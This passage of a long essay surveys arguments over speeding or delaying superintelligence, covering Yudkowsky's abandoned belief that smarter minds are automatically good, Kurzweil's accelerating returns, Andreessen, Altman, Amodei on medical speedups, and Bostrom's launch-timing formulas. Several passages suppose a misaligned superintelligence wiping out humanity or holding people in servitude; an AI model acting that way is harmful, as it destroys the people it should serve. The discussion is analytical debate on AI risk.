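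He also criticised Yudkowsky's newer idea of "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be benevolent. Goertzel suspected that a specific rule such as "be nice to humans" would not survive as a machine repeatedly rewrote itself, while an abstract principle such as growth might. If he was right, a machine would most easily lose the goals most likely to protect humans in particular. He had no evidence beyond intuition. He expected his experiments to test the idea, but conceded that experiments on simple systems would be of limited value, because the event they were meant to predict would overturn earlier expectations.

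### The premise Yudkowsky gave up

By then Yudkowsky had changed his mind. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructed the argument that had convinced him in 1997, warning that his memory might be unreliable. If life has no meaning, the argument went, every outcome is worth nothing and no action is better than any other, so we can ignore that possibility and act as if life has a meaning. People have failed to discover what the meaning is, so we should build a superintelligence to find out. Anyone who objects that it would wipe out humanity must believe either that this is right or that nothing is right or wrong, and if nothing is right or wrong, building it can't be wrong.

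It is sound to ignore the case in which nothing matters. If two actions are equally good in that case, only the cases in which something matters can favour one over the other. The reply to the objection is mistaken because it leaves out the possibility that wiping out humanity is wrong and the machine does it anyway. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind clever enough to work out what is right would be bound to do it. He later saw that he had never stated this assumption, let alone defended it.

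Yudkowsky gave it up gradually. In the 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, although he was already working on Friendly AI. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that he had seen Friendly AI as a precaution and had not yet known whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

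The final break came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced a chosen outcome to happen without any thought. He noticed that this effect, natural selection and human intelligence all narrow the future to a small range of possible outcomes, and he called anything that does so an optimization process. The power to steer the future does not determine where it goes, since the same machine with a different goal would steer toward a different future.

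Yudkowsky later realised that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. It would have converted everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. He was unsure when he realised this, but in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another 2008 essay, he dates his reassessment of the design to late 2002.

A reader called Roko objected that a mind need not pursue a fixed goal, and that he had seen no evidence that minds which modify themselves tend to end up doing so. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not fit the pattern. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a very capable machine could have almost any goal. It does not show that the machines people actually build will have bad goals, but it does undo his earlier case, which depended on such machines automatically being good.

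### From haste to a ban

Without that premise, most of the old arguments weaken or fail. About 150,000 people still die each day that superintelligence is delayed, and Yudkowsky has since had to answer people who raise those deaths against him, but a superintelligence that kills everyone would not save them. There is also little point in beating a superweapon with a superintelligence that may be just as deadly. Delay no longer looks useless, because people could spend the time learning to align AI. The Shiva-Singularity no longer offers consolation, since humanity might die to make room for idle computers.

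The argument about coercion and secrecy holds up best because it concerns governments and developers, not the values of machines. In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought technology enthusiasts were more or less right about the harm regulation does, although he had become more sympathetic to their opponents' complaints about technology.

But he had lost patience with urgency as an excuse. His younger self had not wanted to slow down because so many lives were at stake and nanotechnological weapons were on the way. He now replied that nature "does not accept even the most righteous excuses". If building a safe superintelligence requires a certain level of understanding, it requires that level however good the reason for hurrying.

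In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the AI researcher Shane Legg argued that Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first, because it was one small team among many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. Legg thought the first powerful system was probably the one that mattered, so he preferred to make that system as safe as possible. Another commenter answered that arriving sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky said researchers would not see what the problem required of them until they could stop thinking about their rivals and the time pressure.

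Both sides have a point. Rushing does not make an unsafe design safe, and a careful team that finishes second may achieve nothing. A developer who accepts both points needs a way to slow its rivals.

Yudkowsky helped some of those rivals get started. According to a profile in DT Next, he introduced DeepMind's founders, including Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and Sam Altman has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". New Statesman (2025) notes that Thiel had also provided early funding for Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky may have done more to speed up AI after he stopped wanting to than while he was campaigning for it.

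In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* describes the remedy as delaying superintelligence worldwide until alignment is guaranteed. This contradicts the old rule that nobody should suppress a technology. The worldwide scope partly answers Yudkowsky's old worry about secrecy, because a ban enforced everywhere would leave researchers no country to move to. Such a ban would also require the kind of enforcement he once thought would backfire.

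A demand this strict makes sense only if the danger is very great, and Yudkowsky thinks it is. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, reports that when he first met its reporter, he put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5 percent. If the chance of success today is therefore 0.5 percent, and waiting would raise it to 50 percent, then by the formula given earlier, waiting would be better even if it meant losing almost 99 percent of the value of a good outcome. The limit was 20 percent for someone who puts today's chance at 80 percent. Most of the disagreement between two such people about delay would come from their different estimates of today's chance of success.

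His record of predicting dates wrongly is a good reason to distrust such a precise figure, but his influence makes the figure matter anyway. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no single argument for them to answer, but they identify Yudkowsky as its central figure. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and their critics tell them this work will destroy the world. The narrower point that intelligence does not guarantee goodness does not depend on Yudkowsky's forecasts. Bostrom had made it in 1998, while Yudkowsky still believed the opposite.

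### A singularitarian with safeguards

The word "Singularitarian" stayed in use after the campaign ended, but its meaning broadened. Kurzweil used it for his own vision of technology improving the world, and others apply it to anyone who predicts a singularity. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky once suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists should call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

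David Wood, a British futurist, still has the word "singularitarian" on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he argues that AGI is possible, could arrive within a few decades, would fundamentally change human existence, and would be very hard to control. He thinks the result could be catastrophic or wonderful. The benefits he hopes for include cures for cancer, dementia and ageing.

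Wood rejects the belief that Yudkowsky started with. He observes that more intelligent people are not reliably more ethical, and that an AGI's idea of the highest ethics might not match ours. It might find painlessly killing many humans as acceptable as builders find destroying an ant colony. He adds that the machine people build may have defects that an ideal one would not, and that its makers may prevent it from acting on its own judgement or disable safety mechanisms in their rush to be first. These problems would be dangerous even if Kant was right that a fully rational mind would be fully moral.

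Wood thinks a rush to create AGI is likely because he expects the winner to take everything. The company that created the first AGI might become the richest and most powerful in the world, and the first military power to use one could probably force the others to surrender. He therefore wants safeguards in place before anyone creates an AGI. He compares people hoping to outmanoeuvre one afterwards to chimpanzees hoping to displace humans as the dominant species.

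Wood shares the early activists' hope, but his position is closer to the older meaning of their word. It is mostly a set of beliefs about what AGI could do, and Yudkowsky could now accept nearly all of them while campaigning for a ban. Whether someone who holds these beliefs should want to hurry depends on how long the safeguards would take to develop and what people would lose in the meantime.

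## The case from health and abundance

Most people who want AI to move faster think technology has made people healthier and richer and want more of it sooner, without holding any theory about minds or evolution. Their argument justifies haste only if AI's gains would be large and would come soon enough after AI arrives that the arrival date matters. Kurzweil tried to establish both conditions with a general law of progress.

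### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that progress feeds on itself in living things as well as technology, since both use the best methods of one stage to build the next. As a method becomes cheaper and more effective, people put more resources into it, and growth speeds up. Every method eventually reaches its limits, but another then replaces it and growth continues.

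Computing is his best example. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. The improvement continued as engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips.

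Kurzweil then extends the pattern to progress as a whole, whose rate he thinks doubles about every decade. If a year of progress means the amount made in 2000, the first decade of the century brings 20 years of progress, the second brings 40, and the first half of the third brings another 40, so a century's worth arrives in 25 years. The ten decades together bring roughly 20,000 years of progress by 2100.

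The extension from computing to overall progress is much weaker than the computing data. Anyone can check what a computer cost and how fast it ran, but overall progress has no unit. Kurzweil measures it by the time between "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, and somebody has to decide which changes count. We also remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones, so a list of great changes will probably show them clustered near the present whether or not progress has sped up.

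The physicist Theodore Modis made a different objection. He argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises steeply at first and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling, and that the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth. Suppose something starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and can never exceed 1,000. After five years it has reached 31, where unlimited doubling would have given 32, so someone with only those five years of data could not tell which curve it was following. After ten years it has reached 506 instead of 1,024, and after fifteen years 970 instead of 32,768.

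Kurzweil already accounts for this in his law, which holds that each method levels off but the next one keeps progress accelerating. In 2001 he predicted that engineers would run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019, and told readers not to expect computing to slow down as a result. This pattern fits the history of computing well. It doesn't show that there will always be a next method, so progress overall could still level off.

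Even if computing keeps improving at its current pace, medicine may not keep up. McCarty reports in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, a drop of more than 100,000-fold. The price of making DNA fell only about 200-fold between 2000 and 2020, and has since stayed flat or risen. Biologists now read DNA far better than they understand it. A treatment depends on all these abilities, so the slowest to improve can delay it even when the others improve quickly.

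### Merging with machines and outliving old age

Kurzweil expects people to share in the progress by merging with machines. In his 2001 essay, he predicts that most of civilisation's intelligence will eventually be nonbiological, but that civilisation will remain human because the new minds will descend from ours and many will be enhanced humans. People who stay unenhanced would see the superhuman minds as "transcendent servants", and looking after those people would take only a trivial part of the machines' attention. Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his summary of his recent views, compares AI to the stick that an early hominid picked up to reach a higher branch.

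If Kurzweil is right that people and machines will merge, much of the problem of alignment goes away, since people would not need to control a separate species. But the law of accelerating returns does not imply a merger. It would hold equally well if the machines raced ahead by themselves. Kurzweil says in the same essay that progress will "literally get out of our control", which fits poorly with the servants he promises a few pages later.

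Kurzweil's most famous promise is that people will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to life expectancy for every year that passes. For someone who reached it, the risk of dying would no longer rise with age. In an essay quoted by NAB Amplify, Kurzweil dates this to between 2029 and 2035 for people who are diligent about healthy habits and new therapies. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), he writes in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born.

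Accidents and violence would still kill people. If the yearly risk of death stayed at one in a thousand, roughly what a young adult in a rich country faces now, a person would have about a 37 percent chance of living another thousand years. A thousand-year life is therefore a reasonable consequence of escape velocity, though the date for reaching escape velocity is doubtful.

Kurzweil says that scientific progress currently gives the average American or Briton an extra six to seven weeks of life expectancy a year. Raising that to 52 weeks would take about three doublings. If the rate of medical progress doubled every decade, as his law predicts for progress in general, that would take thirty years and put escape velocity in the 2050s. His earlier date depends on AGI, which he expects by 2029 and thinks will give medicine full mastery of cell biology. At best, his law predicts when AGI will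 arrive, but not how quickly it could cure diseases.

The starting figure of six weeks a year is also generous. According to official statistics, American life expectancy at birth was 78.7 years in 2010 and 78.4 in 2023. Drug overdoses and COVID-19 account for much of the stagnation, so medical science may still have been adding six weeks a year that these deaths offset. But a forecast of how long people will live has to include all causes of death.

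Advocates who promise eternal life within their own lifetimes tend to remind people of religion. In *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. He thought neuroscience was nowhere near understanding how brains produce minds, and that people believed in the singularity less because of the evidence than because they longed to escape death and the world's troubles. He wanted scientists and engineers to work on those troubles instead.

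Kurzweil had answered this charge in his 2005 book. He admitted that the singularity resembles what religions promise, but said he had not gone looking for a substitute faith. As an inventor, he had studied technology trends to time his products, and this work led him to his ideas about the singularity. He added that traditional religion often makes excuses for death, whereas he considers it a tragedy and wants to prevent it.

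Kurzweil's motives don't settle whether he is right, since a conclusion someone hopes for can still be true. But Horgan's charge has some force as a warning about evidence. People are bad at checking good news, especially news that they will not die, so a date for escape velocity deserves more scrutiny when it falls within the forecaster's own expected lifetime.

### Growth, and the charge of murder

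The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Kurzweil's law to make a political argument. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he says economic growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going forever, because rich societies are losing population and resources have limits. He thinks that everything good depends on growth, and that societies without it turn to infighting and eventually collapse.

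In his account, markets and technology reinforce each other. Better technology lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and their spending pays for more invention. The two main inputs to this process are intelligence and energy. If both became almost free, he expects every physical good would become as cheap as a pencil and the Earth could support 50 billion people or more. He defines accelerationism as deliberately pushing technology forward "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns".

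If technological progress speeds up by itself, it doesn't need advocates like Andreessen. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns leaves some room for them, because the feedback it describes includes people deciding to invest in whatever is working. But then the law holds only as long as people keep choosing to invest, and it can't also prove that they should.

The benefits of past technology support the manifesto's argument. Average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900. Vaccines ended smallpox, and the new crops of the Green Revolution fed people who would otherwise have starved. Much of the improvement also came from clean water, sewers and the governments that paid for them, so invention was not the only cause.

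That record shows that technology has been good on the whole, but Andreessen's argument needs it to show that slowing technology down is bad. He claims that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that the missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

Delaying a drug or vaccine can prevent harm or cause it, depending on the product and what people learn in the meantime. In 1960 and 1961, the American drug regulator Frances Kelsey kept asking for more evidence on thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The drug was later found to cause severe birth defects, and her delay spared many American children. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that regulators should have approved COVID-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine, and if he is right, people died because regulators were too cautious.

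The words "any" and "murder" are therefore both too strong. Slowing down a system that writes advertisements kills nobody. And if failing to create something that would save lives were murder, an investor who funded a photo-sharing app when he could have funded a malaria vaccine would be a murderer. A more defensible version of the claim is that delay has victims, even though nobody can name them. This is true, but the manifesto doesn't count the people an AI might kill.

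Andreessen says he is not a utopian because he takes people as they are and expects change to be gradual. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. A critic quoted by the blog Jabberwocking repeated Horgan's charge, calling the manifesto a creed for "the Religion of Progress" and counting 113 uses of "we believe". The religious label fits Andreessen better than Kurzweil, because Kurzweil offers charts to support his claims.

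### Altman's gentle version

Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* is soothing, unlike Andreessen's combative manifesto. Altman (2025) says that the takeoff has started and has so far been much less weird than one would expect. He thinks people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant". With both and good governance, he says, we could in theory have anything else.

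He describes three loops that would get us there. First, AI helps researchers build better AI, and progress would be much faster if they could do a decade's research in a year. Second, profits from AI pay for more data centres. Third, robots could eventually run the mines, trucks and factories needed to build more robots and chip plants. As machines take over the building of data centres, the price of intelligence should fall toward the price of electricity.

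In a February 2025 post, Altman says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it. This makes the gains look harder to get, because each equal step up requires multiplying the resources, for example by ten. The relationship resembles Vinge's half-serious law about software. Altman still expects the investment to pay off because he thinks each step in intelligence is worth vastly more to society than the last. The whole economic case depends on that claim, for which he gives no figures.

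Altman also uses health to argue for building more computing power. In September 2025 he wrote that with ten gigawatts of it, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student, and that nobody wants to choose between the two, "so let's go build". We would face that choice only if a lack of computing power were what prevented a cure, and Altman gives no reason to think it is.

*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, points out that Altman is not a disinterested observer. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi is harsher and accuses him of telling people that everything will be fine when by default it won't be.

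Altman attaches a condition that Andreessen doesn't. He suggests that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. If that order matters, abundance is a reason to hurry only with the second step. Altman doesn't say what developers should do if they learn how to build superintelligence before they learn how to align it, which is the situation most of his critics fear.

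### How much faster medicine could go

The most careful estimate comes from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares its title with the sceptical account of Kurzweil's forecasts mentioned earlier. Amodei, who has since called for AI companies to slow down, asks what would happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning very many copies of a system as capable as the best human experts. He assumes that things go well, so he estimates the potential benefits but says little about how likely they are.

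Amodei borrows a way of thinking from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. The essay names five things that could:

- the speed of the physical world, since cells take time to grow and animals take time to age;
- good data, which biology usually lacks;
- complexity, because changing one part of a living system affects many others;
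- human constraints, such as laws, bureaucracy and people who refuse a treatment;
- the laws of physics, which no amount of intelligence can get around.

For this reason he rejects the idea of a singularity that transforms the world within days. But he thinks intelligence is scarcer in biology than most biologists suppose. He estimates that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

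If making such discoveries mostly takes someone clever enough to notice them, and they mostly don't depend on one another, many AI scientists could work on them at once. Amodei guesses that the discoveries would come at least ten times faster, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments depend on the results of others. He thinks a comparable speed-up could cure or prevent most mental illness.

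Amodei is less sure about poverty. Average income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and corruption and weak institutions keep some countries poor in ways that a clever plan may not fix. He hopes for very fast growth there but says he isn't confident of it. Andreessen assumes that falling prices will spread the gains to everyone. Amodei treats that as an open question, and one more for governments than for laboratories.

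### What intelligence can't hurry

McCarty shares Amodei's hopes for biology but thinks most of today's bottlenecks are physical. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into a cell, a step in nearly every experiment in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. When researchers deleted an important gene in mice, about 40 percent died as newborns and the rest appeared entirely normal.

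One of his examples gives reason to doubt that robots will run laboratories soon. A project in London kept failing, and the team took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was spoiling a reaction. A robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for. A country of geniuses might be good at diagnosing such problems, but only if it could see and handle things in the laboratory.

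Clinical trials are the last and longest stage. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, since it takes thousands of patients to detect a small benefit. Better drugs would show their effects quickly, and he thinks about a year from start to finish is possible. He made the same prediction in a later interview, and Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90 percent of drugs that enter trials fail, and AI might greatly reduce that rate without making each trial shorter.

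Her best evidence is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and nearly 84 percent of osteoporosis drugs in the final phase of trials succeed, compared with about 58 percent for all diseases. Yet only two candidates are in late-stage trials, although new drugs should be arriving quickly if Amodei is right. Proving that a drug prevents fractures costs between $500 million and $1 billion, because a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and wait for some of them to break bones.

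Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls by less than a third, from 12 years to 8.4. AI could still greatly increase the number of new drugs, because companies can run many trials at the same time and fewer would fail. The two sides are partly discussing different things, so Amodei may be right that many new treatments are coming while Teslo is right that the first will take years to reach patients.

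In ageing research, the length of trials is a bigger constraint than the number of drugs. Proving that a treatment makes people live longer could take decades, and researchers who want to improve on it need the result before they start the next trial. Surrogate endpoints could shorten the wait. These are measurements, such as bone density, that predict the outcome and change sooner, and AI could help find them. But it took 12 years to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials, mainly because companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the approval process was slow and obscure, rather than because the science was slow. Trials and delays this long are hard to fit into a forecast of AGI in 2029 and longevity escape velocity by 2035.

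Results so far support this case. The best-established success is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It saves laboratories an enormous amount of work, but finding a protein's shape is an early step toward a drug. In 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug its AI systems had helped design to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. This is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients and mainly tested safety.

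Broader claims are harder to check. Altman wrote in 2025 that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a scientist who writes papers twice as fast has not necessarily learned twice as much. When an AI company announces that its model has made a discovery, outsiders also need to know how much the researchers working with the model had already worked out.

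Narrow tools like AlphaFold, which nobody fears, might deliver most of the cures that people hope to get from a singularity, without anyone having to build a superintelligence. Amodei thinks they couldn't. He says the real gain will come from AI that does everything a biologist does, including choosing and directing experiments, and that people who think of AI as a way to analyse data misunderstand it. He may be right, but nobody has tested this yet, and the case for haste is much weaker if he is wrong.

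Governments could cut some of the delay this year, without any advance in AI, by copying Australia's rules for early trials. Most early trials there can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Teslo reports that people in the industry think this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States, where the regulator must also review the trial plan.

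## The cost of delay to people now alive

Yudkowsky's case for haste in 2000 started from the number of people who die every day, now about 170,000. Even if cures came slowly after superintelligence, delaying it would mean that more people die before the cures reach them. Bostrom makes this argument most precisely in a 2026 working paper, where he asks when superintelligence should arrive if all that matters is how long and how well the people now alive will live.

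According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom already held in the book that the person-affecting view favours speed, but that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad on the impersonal view.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, only more slowly. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a bypass. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much greater risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette that opponents of AI development often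 make, because a person who declines to play is safe, while humanity remains in danger if it declines to build AI.

### Now or never

The simplest version of the model compares only two options, launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73 years) minus its median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that risk, a person would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

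If a launch kills everyone at once with probability *x*, life expectancy after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, perhaps because ageing turned out to be very hard to stop, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

The general rule also allows for life becoming better as well as longer. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

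*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before superintelligence and *m*₁ is the risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before and *q*₁ after. The rule follows because a constant yearly risk *m* gives a life expectancy of 1/*m*, so a life is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ without a launch and (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ with one.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
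|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97 percent figure is just the ratio of 40 to 1,400 expressed another way, so it is only as believable as the forecast of 1,400 years.

The highest tolerable chance of misalignment also depends on what failure would be like. Bostrom assumes that a failed launch kills everyone, but he notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, and says the limit could then plausibly be 100 percent. One reader of the paper on LessWrong raised the opposite possibility, that many people might end up in inescapable servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the limit would fall from 97 percent to about 49 percent.

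### How long to wait

A third option is to wait. That would give researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but some people would die in the meantime, just as a heart patient may die while waiting for a better surgeon.

Bostrom's next model measures this tradeoff. The risk of catastrophe is *p*₀ at the start and falls at a continuous rate *r* as safety research advances, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). If the launch comes after *t* years, the life a person can expect is

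*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The part before the plus sign is the number of years the person can expect to live while waiting. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does. The best time to launch, found by setting the slope of this curve to zero, is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk is already lower than that, waiting only reduces the person's life expectancy.

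The reasoning behind the formula is simple. Another year of waiting saves your life if it prevents a failure that would have killed you, and the chance of that is about *r* times the current risk. It costs you your life if you die during the year and the launch would have succeeded, and the chance of that is about *m*₀ times the chance of success. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as it is more likely to save you than to cost you your life. (There is a small correction for the year you live through while waiting.)

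The table gives some of Bostrom's results. His own table lists 14.3 years for a risk that starts at 95 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, but a reader pointed out that the formula gives 31.4 years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
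| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress on safety favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, people who wait die of old age and gain almost no safety. If it is very fast, a short wait removes most of the danger, leaving little reason to wait longer. The longest waits come at intermediate speeds, when each year still removes enough risk to justify the delay but the work takes many years.

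The formula also covers a case that Bostrom doesn't work out, in which the risk starts at 20 percent and *r* is 0.2. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.225, or about 11 percent. Reaching that level takes (1/0.2) × ln(0.20/0.108), or about three years. A continuous rate of 0.2 means that the risk falls by about 18 percent a year, so this case lies between the 10 percent and 50 percent rows of the table. The best wait is longer than in either row, which is consistent with the longest waits coming at intermediate rates.

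In this example, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting three years raises it to about 1,159. A wait of roughly seven years eliminates the gain. Someone who waited ten years for a launch with a risk below 3 percent would have a life expectancy of only 1,070 years, because the chance of dying during the wait would outweigh the extra safety.

The same tradeoff can be measured in lives. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 186 million people would die during a three-year delay. But if the delay reduced the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 11 percent, it would save, on average, about 750 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, or about four times the number who would die during the delay.

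The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its yearly death risk of one in 40 gives the right average life expectancy but puts too many deaths in the early years. It implies more than 200 million deaths in the first year, or 2.5 percent of the population. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent, because most people now alive are fairly young and most of their deaths are decades away. Using 0.75 percent in the formula lengthens the best wait in the example from three years to about nine, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 3 percent. The right answer is somewhat less than nine years, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. This correction weakens the case for launching quickly, but it doesn't affect the limit of 97 percent, which depends only on life expectancy.

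Slow clinical trials, on the other hand, make almost no difference to the best time to launch. If the cures took ten years to arrive after a successful launch, the best wait in the example would still be about three years, because launching a year later delays the cures by a year however long they take.

### Discounting, better lives and priority to the worse off

Bostrom then changes several assumptions to see how far the best date moves. The example with a 20 percent risk and a rate of 0.2 shows the direction and rough size of each effect.

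Many people care less about a benefit the further away it is. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year today. Most of the 1,400 years then count for little, and the best wait rises from 3.1 to 3.7 years. Discounting has a much bigger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. It lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of extinction and no hope of reducing it should therefore launch at once if they don't discount the future, but never launch if they discount it at this rate.

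Life after superintelligence might also be better. If each year were twice as good as a year now, the best wait in the example, still with discounting, would fall to about 1.3 years. But even an infinitely good life afterwards would not always justify launching at once. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait would still be about four years, because only survivors would enjoy that life. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people then want the better life to start sooner.

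Extra years may also be worth less the more of them a person already has. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. To reflect this, Bostrom uses estimates from health economics in which doubling a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable rather than twice. In the example, this raises the best wait from 1.3 years to about 2.6. But health economists have never had to value a life of 1,400 years, so applying their estimates to one is a guess.

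All these calculations are for an average person, and people's interests differ. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a later one, while a healthy young person can wait longer. Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and Bostrom argues that doing so here would favour an earlier launch. He says that the poor have fewer years left on average than the rich, even though poor countries have younger populations, because their life expectancy is shorter.

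One view of fairness favors a later launch. It holds that dying before about seventy is a great misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the most to lose from an early launch, while the old have already had their share. Bostrom accepts that the best date would be significantly later on this view, but he rejects it because he thinks people value old age less only because it now brings illness, pain and loneliness. Even so, old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

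People also care about one another. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for her sake, and Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety research may not advance steadily. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases, one before AGI exists and one from then until developers deploy it at scale.

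Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still apply. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it in their research. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by slower progress once the easier problems are solved. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for the next year. It then falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year indefinitely after that.

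In most cases, the best plan is to pause for a few months to a few years after AGI arrives. For example, if AGI were available today with a 20 percent risk, the best wait would be 1.3 years, by which time the risk would have nearly halved.

The length of the best pause depends heavily on these assumptions. Many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because the two periods of fast progress end at those points. Bostrom explains why progress might come in a burst, but he has no data on how large the burst would be or how long it would last. If the gains from the burst took five years to arrive, the best pauses would often be much longer.

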